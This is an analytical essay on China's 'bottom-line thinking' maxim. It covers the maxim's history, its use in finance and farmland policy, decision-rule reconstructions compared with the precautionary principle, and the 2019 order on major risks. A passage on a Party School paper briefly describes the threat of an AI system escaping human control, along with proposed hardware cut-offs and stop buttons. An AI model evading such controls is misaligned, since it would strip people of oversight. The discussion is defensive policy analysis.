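# Bottom-line thinking and catastrophic technological risk: the principle and its use in Chinese policy

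## What bottom-line thinking means and where the phrase comes from

Bottom-line thinking (底线思维, *dixian siwei*) is a maxim of the Chinese Communist Party. Officials who follow it prepare for the worst case, decide which outcomes must not happen, and then aim for the best result they can get. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary since 2012, has made it a stock phrase of Chinese government, and officials invoke it in banking, epidemic control, workplace safety, artificial intelligence and other fields. The closest principle outside China is the precautionary principle, which holds that serious possible harm can justify protective action before the science is settled.

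Xi's formula has hardly changed over the years. A study text for Party members, *提高解决改革发展基本问题的本领* (roughly, "Improving the ability to solve basic problems of reform and development"), gives the standard version. In everything they do, officials should prepare for the bad outcome and strive for the best one; only then will they be ready, keep calm when something happens, and hold the initiative. Xi's point about initiative is that people who have already thought through a disaster can still choose what to do when it comes, instead of only reacting as unprepared people must. In February 2021, the news site Huanqiu reported, he told Party members to look to the worst, prepare as fully as possible and work for the best.

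Xi was using the phrase by 10 December 2013. The Institute of Party History and Literature's *习近平关于防范风险挑战、应对突发事件论述摘编* (2020), an official collection of 404 dated passages by Xi on risks and emergencies, quotes it from his speech that day to the Central Economic Work Conference, the yearly meeting at which the leadership sets economic policy. China was trying to move from middle to high income, a stage at which Xi expected more conflicts and risks. He said growth could slow but must not fall below the bottom line. He named overcapacity, local government debt, property, shadow banking and mass protests as danger points, and he wanted to stop local trouble from spreading to the whole system.

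### Worst case, floor, preparation

The maxim runs together three activities that an official can perform separately, and often does.

Imagining the worst case is the most familiar of them. The Party study text advises officials to err on the side of pessimism, and to picture the situation as more complicated and the challenge more severe than they otherwise would.

Setting a bottom line takes imagination, but someone must also decide which losses the country can and cannot bear. Hangzhou Normal University's *党委理论学习中心组学习资料汇编* (2021), a reader for its Party committee's study sessions, defines a bottom line as a boundary that no one may cross and as the critical point at which a thing changes its nature. Everything above that line is negotiable, and some of it may have to be given up.

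Bottom-line thinking also involves making sure the bottom line holds. In January 2018, Xi compared this to repairing a barrel. A barrel with one short stave holds less water, but a barrel with a hole in the bottom holds none, so repairing the base matters more than lengthening the stave. Guarding against major risks, he said, is repairing the base. In October 2015, he had described the aim as trying to ensure that no major risk appears, or that the country can withstand it and get through if one does. This aim covers both prevention and resilience, and a government can be good at only one of them.

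A small case from Xi's years as Party secretary of Zhejiang, a coastal province that typhoons hit often, shows all of this. According to the Hangzhou reader, he set the goal of typhoon work as no deaths and few injuries, and called for better engineering works, emergency plans, public awareness and organisation. He also said he would rather take precautions ten times and have nine prove unnecessary than fail to take them the one time they were needed. The goal sets a floor that anyone can check, and Xi openly accepted that nine alarms in ten might be wasted. That trade-off is worthwhile when an alarm lasts a day or two, but much harder to judge when the alarm shuts an industry for years.

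English translations tend to convey either the worst case or the floor, but not both. *Safeguarding National Security* (2020), from the state magazine Beijing Review, uses "worst-case scenario thinking", and *百个双语词汇98底线思维* (2021), a bilingual glossary entry from Xi'an International Studies University, uses "Preparing for Worst-Case Scenarios". Neither phrase includes the floor. China Policy's *baseline thinking*, a 2020 brief from a research firm, keeps the floor in its title, but the phrase doesn't suggest disaster to a newcomer. The glossary's Chinese text describes a thinker who calculates the risks, estimates the worst case and *accepts* it, while its English text omits the acceptance. Accepting the worst is sound advice for someone with stage fright, but it fits badly with a floor that must never give way.

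### The line back to Mao

Party writers present the maxim as an inheritance from Mao Zedong, with some justification. At the Party's Seventh Congress in 1945, with victory over Japan near, Mao listed seventeen difficulties that might still lie ahead and told senior cadres to be ready for extraordinary ones. Xi has cited the speech. Kong (2022) makes the fullest scholarly case in *论毛泽东对底线思维的探索与思考* ("On Mao Zedong's exploration of bottom-line thinking"), collecting passages in which Mao urges the Party to base its policy on the worst possibility. In one passage, very close to Xi's formula, Mao speaks of thinking of the good and bad sides of everything and preparing for the bad while striving for the good. Kong also reports that Xi has praised this habit of Mao's as political experience and wisdom.

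In these quotations, Mao talks about difficulties, dark prospects and readiness, but he doesn't use the phrase "bottom-line thinking". Kong groups the remarks under that term and traces the idea further back, to Engels, Lenin and the classical Chinese literature on danger in times of peace. Mao also puts less emphasis on a fixed floor than on expecting the worst. The lineage is therefore partly a later construction, although the advice itself is old.

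The Hangzhou reader similarly finds the method throughout Xi's own career in Zhejiang, in pilot schemes, pollution control, poverty relief and the discipline of officials. Much of what it cites is ordinary prudence, but Xi did speak of a "bottom line" when he said that state assets must not leak away as the province restructured its state firms. Zhang Weiwei, a Fudan University professor and prominent defender of Xi, goes further and claims that the method passed in a single line from Mao through Deng Xiaoping to Xi. China Policy points out that he made the claim while answering Western criticism of Beijing's policy in Hong Kong. Such a lineage gives a planning habit the authority of the Party's founders, which helps explain why officials repeat the phrase so readily.

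### Holistic national security and extreme cases

The maxim belongs to a larger doctrine, holistic national security (总体国家安全观), which Xi set out on 15 April 2014 and which extends national security well beyond armies and borders. He described the people's security as the aim, political security as the root and economic security as the base, with military, cultural and social security as safeguards and the promotion of international security as a support. The list of fields has since grown to about twenty, including nuclear security, biosecurity, ecology, data and artificial intelligence. The doctrine therefore covers nuclear accidents as well as military threats, and the Party claims leadership over the response to both.

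In 2023 a companion phrase, extreme-case thinking (极限思维, *jixian siwei*), became prominent. On 30 May of that year Xi told the Party's National Security Commission to hold to both kinds of thinking and to be ready for high winds, rough waves and even dangerous storms. In English reports, "worst-case" can refer to either phrase. It translates bottom-line thinking in the "worst-case and extreme scenarios" published by China's State Council, but extreme-case thinking in CNN's "bottom-line thinking and worst-case-scenario thinking" (2023).

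The two differ, at least in Meng's *The Value and Significance of Bottom-Line Thinking Amidst Profound Changes*. The word for "extreme" comes from the mathematical term for a limit. A planner deduces how a problem would look under the most unfavourable conditions and asks what would still work. For natural disasters, Meng recommends raising the design standards of protective works and building in redundancy, since nobody can predict which secondary disasters a flood or an earthquake will set off. Meng applies the same method to social conflict at home and to pressure from abroad, using the Third Front as the example for the latter. In this 1960s programme, China built an industrial base deep in its interior for fear of attack by the United States or the Soviet Union. China did this "regardless of the economic cost", and Meng credits it with preventing a war.

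That claim is hard to test. No invasion came, but that would also be true if neither power had meant to invade. Anyone who defends an expensive precaution by pointing to a disaster that did not happen has the same problem, and wording that leads officials to ignore cost makes it worse.

### How far the phrase stretches

China Policy's brief gives examples of how widely the phrase was used by 2020. Officials and commentators had applied "bottom-line thinking", or just "bottom line", to rules for online speech (seven of them in 2013), poverty relief, the economic strategy of relying more on the home market, and safety in a Hubei town after a deadly explosion at a chemical plant. In December 2019, Xi had urged Macao's police and other disciplined services to use bottom-line thinking to guard against subversion.

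The meaning of "bottom line" varies by policy area. In typhoon work it is a limit on harm. In poverty relief it was closer to a delivery target, which local officials had to meet despite any floods or epidemics. In the Hangzhou reader's chapter on clean government it is a standard of conduct, with political loyalty first, then personal morality, then Party rules and the law. An official who tells subordinates to "strengthen bottom-line thinking" may therefore be asking for stronger protection against disasters, better figures or obedience.

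### Lines in words and lines in numbers

It also matters how precisely the line is stated. In finance, for example, the 2017 Party congress ordered regulators to "hold the bottom line of no systemic financial risks". The People's Bank of China's *Hold the Bottom Line of No Systemic Financial Risks*, an essay that followed the congress, explains where the danger lies and who is to watch for it. Total debt was 247 percent of national output at the end of 2016, and corporate debt was 165 percent, above what the bank calls the international warning line. Regulators had each watched only their own area, and risks passed between them. The remedy was to create a committee under the State Council (China's cabinet) to coordinate them, strengthen the central bank's role, and make local governments responsible for local institutions.

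The authorities monitor indicators for this line, but no number defines it. The central bank could report corporate debt above a recognised warning level and still judge the general situation favourable. The authorities decide whether a given bank failure or market crash counts as "systemic", perhaps after the event.

The farmland line, by contrast, is a specific number. The Chinese government intends to keep at least 1.8 billion mu (120 million hectares) of arable land so that the country can feed itself. (Officials usually call this a red line, meaning a limit that must not be crossed, but it is also a bottom line because it is a minimum that policy must preserve.) Surveyors can measure farmland, and auditors can catch a county that has lost too much of it. But an official who must meet a target may put the figure ahead of the food supply. For example, a county can build over good paddy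 and clear a stony hillside to replace it, which keeps the total area the same but reduces the harvest. Even so, it is much easier to expose a false figure than to show that someone has broken a promise of "no systemic risk".

### When the risk is political

In January 2019 Xin Ming, a theorist at the Central Party School, published a list of bottom lines in the school's paper, *Study Times*. According to an English summary by the Indian research centre CCAS, these were that no one may challenge Party rule, there must be no systemic financial risk, China must control key technologies, and no one may breach environmental red lines or sacrifice core national interests. Xin also warned that the risks China faced would hurt, but that desperately grabbing the quickest way out, or lurching from one policy to another, could bring bigger risks. His warning reflects the logic of bottom-line thinking,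 which is to put up with pain as long as no bottom line is crossed.

Xin's list strikingly puts environmental limits alongside a political one. A toxicologist can say roughly what happens when a river passes a pollution limit, but the first item on the list protects a government from its rivals, and the harm it guards against is harm to the Party. Xi had also grouped political risks with other kinds two days earlier, when he opened a seminar for provincial and ministerial leaders on preventing major risks. According to Xinhua's *防范化解各领域重大风险,习近平有明确要求* (2019), the fields he covered included politics, ideology and Party building as well as the economy and technology.

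In January 2016, in a passage reprinted by the Institute of Party History and Literature, Xi said that risks in different fields reinforce one another. He said that small risks grow large, local ones become systemic, and economic, social, cultural and ecological ones become political, until they endanger the Party's hold on power and the security of the state. He repeated the point about political risk in June 2018. In January 2018, he had said that bottom-line thinking fundamentally meant that officials should guard against every risk, but above all against those that could delay or interrupt the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation".

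For the engineer at a chemical plant, the risk is an explosion. For the county's Party secretary, the risk also includes angry families, online posts and questions about who approved the site. Their interests usually align, since preventing an explosion also prevents the protests that would follow. They conflict when news of a danger is itself damaging, because silence then lowers the political risk but raises the physical one. China Policy saw this in Wuhan, where sounding the alarm about a new virus served the public but departed from the Party's line, and so was politically risky for whoever did it.

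An official's use of the phrase is therefore weak evidence that anyone became safer. Better evidence comes from the answers to a few questions, which apply to virus laboratories as well as coal mines. Did officials name the worst case before it happened, or only afterwards? Did they set a line, and could an outsider tell whether it had been crossed? Who monitored it, and did those monitors answer to people who stood to gain from crossing it? When events came close to the line, did someone stop the work or move the line? What losses did holding the line cause, and who bore them?

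## Bottom-line thinking as a decision rule, compared with the precautionary principle

The Party texts on bottom-line thinking contain no formula. Xi's advice to prepare for the bad outcome and strive for the best one does not specify how bad an outcome must be before an official gives up a plan, whether the plan is acceptable if that outcome is very unlikely, or how to choose among the remaining plans. Comparing the maxim with other principles of precaution requires filling these gaps, so any decision rule drawn from it is a reconstruction, and a Party theorist might reject parts of it. Putting numbers into the rule is still useful because it shows which choices an official has to make when applying the maxim.

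### Maximin, expected value and the floor rule

Decision theorists lay out a choice as a table. Each row is an option, each column is a way the world might turn out, and each cell holds a number for how good or bad the result would be. When planners can attach a probability to each column, they face what theorists call risk. When they can list the columns but not the probabilities, they face Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, who drew the distinction in 1921. Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives the example of whether at least a hundred million people will be alive in 10,000 years. The probability is presumably above 0 and below 100 percent, but nobody has much basis for narrowing it further.

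Maximin is the plainest of the cautious rules. The planner finds the worst number in each row and picks the row where that number is least bad. If v(a, s) is the value of option a when the world turns out as s, the planner picks the option with the highest

min v(a, s), taken over all s.

The maximin rule, which selects the option with the best worst case, requires only a ranking of outcomes, not their probabilities. It can also lead to odd choices. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. A follower of maximin takes the first, giving up a chance of 15 to avoid a worst case that is one point lower.

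A planner who maximises expected value uses every cell. The planner multiplies each number by its probability p(s), adds up the row, and picks the option with the highest

Σ p(s) × v(a, s).

A huge loss counts heavily here even when it is unlikely, but any finite loss is acceptable if its probability is low enough.

A floor rule has two stages. The planner first fixes a floor F and discards every option whose worst outcome falls below it, keeping only those with min v(a, s) ≥ F. The planner then chooses the remaining option with the best expected value. In 2003 the philosopher Martin Peterson published a rule very close to the first stage. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his rule removes an act from the list of options if there is any non-zero probability that its outcome falls below some constant c. The rule does not cover how to choose among the remaining acts.

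The floor rule suits the Chinese maxim better than maximin does because the maxim includes the words "strive for the best". A planner using maximin has no reason to consider good outcomes except to break a tie, so the choice would otherwise stay the same even if the best case of a risky project rose from a modest profit to a cure for cancer. Xi asks officials both to guard against the worst and to pursue the best, and a floor rule applies these instructions in separate stages. Using expected value in the second stage is an assumption, because the Party texts don't mention averages. An official who took "the best" literally might choose whichever remaining option had the most attractive best case.

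Many planners can't promise that a loss will never happen, only that it is very unlikely. For them there is a probabilistic version of the floor:

P(loss > L) ≤ α.

L is the loss to avoid, and α (alpha) is the highest probability of exceeding L that the planner will tolerate. Bank risk managers use a limit of this form when they cap the chance that a portfolio loses more than a set sum. Setting α to zero restores the strict floor.

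### A worked example

Suppose an agency must decide whether to release a product, such as a modified crop or new software. It can release the product everywhere, release it in stages with a way to recall it, or not release it. The numbers below are invented and their units are arbitrary.

| Option | Benign (0.989) | Serious (0.01) | Catastrophic (0.001) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | −200 | −100,000 | −3.1 |
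| Staged release | 80 | −50 | −2,000 | 76.62 |
| No release | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The expected value of full release is 98.9 − 2 − 100 = −3.1, and that of staged release is 79.12 − 0.5 − 2 = 76.62. An agency that follows maximin compares the worst cases (−100,000 for full release, −2,000 for staged release and 10 for no release) and releases nothing. An agency that instead sets a floor of −5,000 rules out full release and then prefers staged release to no release. It would have made the same choice by expected value alone.

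The two methods lead to different choices when the catastrophe becomes less likely. If its probability falls to 0.0001 and that of the benign outcome rises to 0.9899, full release has an expected value of 86.99 and staged release 78.49, so an agency that maximises expected value releases the product everywhere. The floor still rules this out, because the worst outcome is as bad as before. The agency gives up about 8.5 units of expected value by keeping the floor.

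To do better, the agency would have to estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster more finely than anyone can. If the probability of the serious outcome stays at 0.01, the two kinds of release have equal expected value when the chance of catastrophe is about one in 5,400. An analyst who puts that chance at one in 5,000 should recommend staged release, and one who puts it at one in 6,000 should recommend full release. An agency with a floor doesn't need to settle that disagreement, and in this table it gives up at most 18.3 units by being cautious, however improbable the catastrophe becomes.

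The decision then depends heavily on where the agency sets the floor. Any floor from −2,000 down to just above −100,000 leads to staged release. A floor of −1,000 rules out everything except no release, which is also what maximin chooses, and the agency loses an option with an expected value of 76.62. An official can change the decision from staged release to no release by moving the floor from −5,000 to −1,000, perhaps without looking at any evidence about the product.

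With a probabilistic floor, the decision depends on the evidence again. Let L be 5,000 and α be one in 2,000. Full release fails this test if the probability of catastrophe is 0.001 and passes if it is 0.0001, in which case the agency would choose it. But this also brings back the argument about tiny probabilities. Risk also accumulates across decisions, so an α that looks strict for one decision may be lax for a whole industry. If an agency approves a hundred products, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is nearly 10 percent.

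The table also treats the outcomes as fixed, whereas the maxim requires officials to work to make the bottom line hold. Suppose engineers found a recall method that cut the worst case of a full release to −4,000. With the original probabilities, full release would then meet the floor and be worth 92.9, more than staged release. Such preparation lets a planner meet the floor and keep most of the benefit, which is probably the most attractive reading of Xi's formula.

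Sometimes no option is sure to meet the bottom line. For example, a provincial governor who vows that nobody will die in a typhoon can't guarantee it with any available measure. The governor then can't use the strict rule to choose a plan and needs a second rule, such as choosing the plan most likely to prevent all deaths. The Party texts don't provide a second rule either.

### A Party School version for AI

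Weng Chunlu, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, has tried to turn the maxim into a design method for AI. In *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* (2025), Weng asks how to prevent an AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl. The paper's worst case is an AI system that escapes human control, followed by a collapse of values, science and social order. Weng argues that designers should treat such scenarios as certain to happen, rather than as low-probability statistical events.

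As a rule for deciding whether to release a system, this amounts to maximin. If the catastrophe in the table is certain, the agency compares −100,000, −2,000 and 10, and releases nothing. Weng doesn't want that result and denies that planning for the worst means limiting technical progress. The advice makes more sense for designing safeguards once someone has decided to build the system, because an engineer who assumed that the system would never fail would have no reason to add them. Weng proposes a physical cut-off that works independently of the software, like the relay that trips an electrical circuit, and a basic offline system to maintain water and power in a city run by AI.

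Weng also wants to adjust safety thresholds as AI changes, because a fixed threshold may hold back harmless technology or stop protecting anyone when conditions shift. This is sensible, but it lets developers argue for a looser threshold whenever the present one is inconvenient. To guard against this, Weng would require that whoever changes a threshold explain the reasons to outside reviewers, and that users who lose out be compensated. The paper gives no number for any threshold.

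### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle grew out of a different complaint, that governments had waited too long for proof of harm. Asbestos is a standard example. By the time scientists had established its link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

The weak form of the precautionary principle removes one excuse for delay. Under the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures, though they may have other reasons to wait. The strong form creates a duty to act. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up a well-known version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. They held that people should take precautions when an activity threatens health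 or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that the activity's proponent should bear the burden of proof. In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein counts at least twenty definitions of the principle, not all of them compatible.

Sunstein thinks the weak form is trivial, since nobody demands absolute proof before acting. The philosopher Daniel Steel disagrees, and the record partly supports him. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found a pattern of serious harm from delay. He also found that the cases critics had called excessive precaution often involved no regulation at all. Where there was regulation, it was mostly limited and easy to reverse, such as the warning label required on American products containing the sweetener saccharin.

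Steel's version of the principle comes close to bottom-line thinking. A regulator first selects a safety target and defines harm as failure to meet it. The regulator then requires as little evidence as possible before acting, so long as the rule doesn't also forbid the precaution it recommends, and picks the cheapest adequate measure. The target serves as the bottom line. But Steel, like most writers on precaution, is mainly concerned with how much evidence should be needed before acting. The Chinese maxim applies equally to dangers that scientists understand well, such as typhoons, for which Xi told Zhejiang's officials to prepare for the worst.

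The European Union's treaty prescribed the precautionary principle for environmental policy without defining it. The *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set out how the European Commission meant to use it, partly to stop governments from passing off trade protection as caution. It cited a 1998 judgment on the ban on British beef exports during the epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease. The Court of Justice had held that European institutions could protect human health without waiting for the reality and seriousness of a risk to become fully apparent.

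The Commission began with a "chosen level of protection", which it called a political decision about how much risk a society will accept. Measures had to be proportionate to that level, consistent with earlier ones, and open to review as the science developed. The Commission said measures must not aim for zero risk, which rarely exists, although a total ban might sometimes be the only response. The chosen level of protection is the part of the European approach that most resembles a bottom line.

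### Conditions for maximin and the safe minimum standard

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a way to keep maximin for the cases that suit it. He borrowed from John Rawls, who had used the rule in his theory of justice. Sunstein quotes Gardiner's opening example. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the probabilities, B is the obvious choice. Gardiner proposed that planners follow maximin when four conditions hold:

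- They have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable worst outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The release example does not meet the first two conditions. Its probabilities are known, and an agency guaranteed a payoff of 10 would presumably still care about the chance of getting 80. If the benign payoffs of full and staged release were only 12 and 11, and nobody knew the probabilities, declining to release would look quite reasonable.

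Gardiner thought the principle fitted climate change because the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, seemed manageable for the world economy. Sunstein replies that a society can't care "very little" about much more expensive energy and the unemployment and poverty that would probably follow. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) argue in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* that the single chooser in Rawls's thought experiment faces two well-defined options, one of them safe, while a government cutting emissions doesn't know in detail what a working carbon-free energy system would look like. Its policies may drive polluting industry abroad, or bring to power a party that abandons climate policy. A principle for choosing between a catastrophe and a cheap precaution doesn't help much when the precaution carries large risks of its own.

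The size of the worst case still matters. Sunstein suggests that regulators without probabilities ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. They can often give rough answers to both questions. But the floor rule rests partly on a different idea. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two grounds for focusing on the worst case. Under ambiguity aversion, people who lack sharp probabilities decide as if the odds were unfavourable. Under risk avoidance, people give more weight to bad outcomes for their own sake. Gardiner's conditions depend on ambiguity aversion, but an agency that keeps its floor even when the probability is known to be 0.0001 needs risk avoidance as its ground.

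In 1952 the Berkeley economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a similar floor for conservation, a safe minimum standard for resources that people can destroy irreversibly, such as a species or a soil. Managers should keep the stock out of the critical zone, where recovery becomes impossible or prohibitively expensive. Above that zone, they can weigh costs and benefits in the ordinary way. For example, a fishery manager would protect a minimum breeding population and let boats compete for the rest.

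Richard Bishop, another economist, restated the standard in 1978 with an exception: society should keep to it unless the cost is unacceptably large. The exception makes the standard easier to defend but also easier to evade, because someone must decide what cost is unacceptable. Chinese officials speak of bottom lines as though they had no such exception. In practice, a government that finds a line too expensive must either make an exception or redefine the line, and an exception is easier to see.

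### Three objections

In a 1975 critique of Rawls, the economist John Harsanyi argued against maximin with the example of a New Yorker who is offered a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. A follower of maximin would have to stay in New York, however small the chance of a crash. Economists often describe maximin as infinitely risk-averse, because no gain, however large or likely, can make up for a slightly worse worst case.

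Sunstein answers that the charge presupposes probabilities, which someone facing pure Knightian uncertainty doesn't have. The reply works, but it limits maximin to few cases. The New Yorker's case fails Gardiner's first condition because airlines have excellent accident statistics. Sunstein himself thinks pure uncertainty is rare in regulation, where officials can often say, for example, that a risk lies between 1 and 5 percent.

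A strict floor is more vulnerable to Harsanyi's objection than Gardiner's maximin is, because its users keep to it even when they know the odds. If death lies below the New Yorker's floor, the rule forbids the flight, but it also forbids crossing the street to the job at home. The probabilistic version handles the case better, because it lets people fly when the chance of a crash is below what they will tolerate. A near-absolute floor is easier to justify for irrecoverable losses. An insurer can rely on averages because it covers thousands of houses, but a country has no later chance to make up for a disaster from which it can't recover.

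Sunstein's own objection is to the strong precautionary principle, which he says requires regulation wherever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation creates risks too. For example, banning a genetically modified crop may protect an ecosystem but deprive poor people of cheap food. He therefore concludes in *Precautions & nature* that the principle forbids "regulation, inaction, and every step in between".

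Alan Randall, an economist who defends precaution, replies that this holds only if every risk triggers the principle, however small, and if the dangers of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions of the principle require a serious threat, and the dangers are often far from equal. The release example partly supports him. Suppose the product is a crop that would have prevented a famine, so withholding it could lead to an outcome of −6,000. A floor of −5,000 then rules out both full release and no release but allows staged release, so the floor can guide a choice even when inaction is dangerous. A floor of −1,000, however, rules out all three options, and Sunstein is right. A planner who sets floors only for harm from new technology, and not for harm from doing without it, will not notice this problem.

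The last objection is that someone can always imagine a worse case. If someone suggests a one-in-a-billion chance that the product leads to human extinction, any meaningful floor rules the product out. Someone else can then invent an equally remote scenario in which withholding it leads to extinction. The usual reply is to exclude far-fetched scenarios. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster observes that scholars of the precautionary principle agree on little else, but seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility before it warrants precaution.

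That is the right reply, but it makes the floor rule partly dependent on probability. As Sunstein notes of Gardiner's fourth condition, people who dismiss an outcome as unrealistic have already judged how likely it is. Planners would do better to make the cut-off explicit, as nuclear engineers do when they specify the accidents that a plant must be able to withstand. They should also expect difficulty with risks near the cut-off. The European Commission allows risk assessors with poor data to adopt a worst-case hypothesis, but warns that combining many such hypotheses will exaggerate the real risk. It accepts this exaggeration in return for some assurance that nobody has underestimated the danger. The call for extreme-case thinking pushes Chinese officials further in the same direction, and no one has set a limit for them.

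### How far the European comparison holds

In an October 2023 study of AI safety in China, Concordia, a Beijing consultancy in the field, reported that several leading Chinese experts had emphasised bottom-line thinking. It described the idea as similar to the precautionary principle in EU policymaking. The two principles do share an attitude, but they are much less alike in procedure. Both can justify acting before a danger has been proved, and both give special weight to serious harm.

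The two principles differ in when they apply. Under the Commission's guidelines, officials invoke the precautionary principle only after someone has identified a potentially dangerous effect and scientists have evaluated it and found the evidence too incomplete to determine the risk. A minority scientific view can count if its holders are credible. Chinese officials need no such finding to practise bottom-line thinking, since the maxim is to imagine what could go wrong in everything they do. This may help with a new technology that has no accident record, but it also lets them cite the maxim whether or not a fear is well founded.

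In the EU, who must prove that a product is safe or dangerous depends on the product. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must show that their products are safe before selling them. For most other goods, consumers and their associations must demonstrate the danger, according to *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary on EUR-Lex. Authorities can shift the burden to the producer when they take a precautionary measure, but only case by case. Bottom-line thinking makes Chinese officials answerable to their superiors for disasters they should have foreseen, but it does not allocate the burden of proof between companies and the public. A Chinese statute may separately require a company to prove that its product is safe.

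Bottom-line thinking and the precautionary principle come closest to open disagreement over costs. The European Commission requires a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, in the short and long term. This comparison covers more than economics, and it gives public health more weight than money. Xi's formula contains no such requirement. His tolerance of false typhoon alarms implies a judgement that they do little harm compared with deaths, but the formula doesn't oblige officials to make or publish that judgement.

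The two principles differ most in who may challenge a decision. The EU's Court of Justice can review binding precautionary measures, but it does so lightly where the institutions have broad discretion, looking mainly for manifest error or misuse of power. Foreign governments can also bring challenges through the World Trade Organization. Its members may adopt provisional food-safety and plant-health measures when scientific evidence is insufficient, but they must base them on the available information, seek better evidence, and review the measures within a reasonable time. A country that fails to meet any of these requirements can lose its case. Chinese companies and citizens can sue government agencies over particular decisions, but that right comes from administrative law. Bottom-line thinking gives them no additional grounds to argue that a floor is too low or needlessly strict.

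Concordia's comparison therefore fits the European idea of a chosen level of protection better than it fits the precautionary principle as a whole. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #1*, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, called safety "the bottom line that must be upheld" and wanted humanity to be able to press a stop button at critical moments. An engineer could test a stop button, but to turn the remark into a European-style rule, a government would also have to specify who runs the test, what happens to a developer that fails it, and how outsiders can contest the result.

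## The 2019 order to prevent major risks and the COVID-19 epidemic

On 21 January 2019, Xi opened a seminar on major risks, where he ordered provincial and ministerial leaders to put bottom-line thinking into practice. Hundreds of senior officials came to Beijing for it, according to South China Morning Post's *Be vigilant about threats to China's stability and reforms*, and about a dozen provinces rescheduled their annual people's congresses so that their leaders could attend. China was in a trade war with the United States and had just reported its slowest growth in decades.

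Xi covered seven fields of risk: politics, ideology, the economy, science and technology, society, the external environment and Party building. In the official summary, Xinhua's *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks*, he tells officials to watch for "black swans" and guard against "grey rhinos". A black swan is a shock that nobody foresaw. A grey rhino is a large, visible danger that people neglect, such as a town's mounting debt. Officials can list grey rhinos and assign each one to a department, but because they can't list black swans, they have to prepare by keeping capacity in reserve and noticing odd signals early. An epidemic of a new virus has features of both. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, anyone could expect another epidemic eventually, but nobody could say when or where it would start or which pathogen would cause it.

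In science and technology, Xi wanted an early-warning system for security risks and faster legislation on artificial intelligence, gene editing, medical diagnostics, autonomous driving, drones and service robots. (Laws on biotechnology and rules for AI followed in later years.) The same passage deals with national laboratories, wasteful duplication of research and the need to catch up where China is weak. "Security" in this field therefore meant protection both from a technology's dangers and from lacking the technology. A ministry could speed up work for the second purpose that it would slow down for the first.

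Xi ordered four mechanisms, which the summary lists in a single sentence. Chen Yixin, secretary-general of the Party commission that oversees the police and courts, explained them in an essay that June. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, translated the essay in *Chinese President Xi Jinping's Philosophy on Risk Management*.

- Risk assessment: officials regularly survey their own area for risk factors and early signs of trouble, and work out countermeasures.
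- Assessment of decisions: nobody takes a major decision without first assessing its risks.
- Coordination: departments share information about risks and act together.
- Assigned responsibility: each level answers for the risks in its charge and may not pass the blame to another.

Any safety manager would recognise the first three. The fourth affects how well the others work, because an official held responsible for a danger has a reason to look for it but also to keep it off the record. Chen sets no threshold at which an official must give a warning, and offers no protection to someone whose warning turns out to be wrong. He asks cadres to know from the hiss of the wind that a tiger is coming. Melanie Hart and Jordan Link, who wrote the introduction for the Center for American Progress, thought that lower-level officials would find some of the directives nearly impossible to interpret. Chen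 mentions risks from the natural world once, and none of his five "campaigns" concerns disease. They are against foreign infiltration, terrorism and cults, organised crime, "color revolutions" and hostile opinion online.

### One town's plan

By May 2019 the order had reached Niangziguan, a town of 11,446 people on the border between Shanxi and Hebei provinces. The Niangziguan Town CCP Committee's *Notice on the Issuance of the Niangziguan Town Program for Resolutely Waging* (2019) cites Xi's speech, repeats its references to black swans and gray rhinos, and sets 43 tasks. The first is to prevent a color revolution, a popular uprising like those that brought down governments in Georgia and Ukraine. CSIS, the Washington research centre that published the English version, comments in *How the CCP Governs* that many of the listed risks are understandable and others seem fanciful or remote.

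Much of the plan repeats the order, but the town made some changes. It dropped Xi's field of external risks and added two of its own, ecology and workplace safety. It named places where accidents were likely, such as the long downhill roads, tunnels and bridges that lorries use to carry hazardous chemicals. It also listed badly run open-pit mines, coal waste, and an online lending platform whose affairs the town was still trying to settle. The plan set a timetable for Xi's first mechanism, requiring every village to survey its risks every half month (the English translation wrongly says every six months). The town would count the results in officials' performance evaluations.

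The plan's bottom lines are that the town must have no event that affects political security, no major incident of public opinion, no systemic economic risk, no large-scale protest and no major accident. For cases where news of a danger is itself damaging, the plan requires officials to stop emergencies of high public concern from growing into "public opinion storms". It also lists healthcare among the topics that hostile forces might exploit.

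Sixteen of the 43 tasks concern political and ideological risks, and two concern workplace safety. Infectious disease gets one sentence, in a task that also covers food and medicines. The sentence lists AIDS, tuberculosis and avian flu and calls for officials to prevent public health emergencies, but gives no instructions for a clinic faced with an illness it can't identify. This example comes from one town in Shanxi, so it isn't evidence of what officials in other provinces had planned, but it shows how Xi's order could keep its vocabulary as it passed down the hierarchy and still lead to almost no new preparation for an epidemic.

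### A warning system that needed a diagnosis

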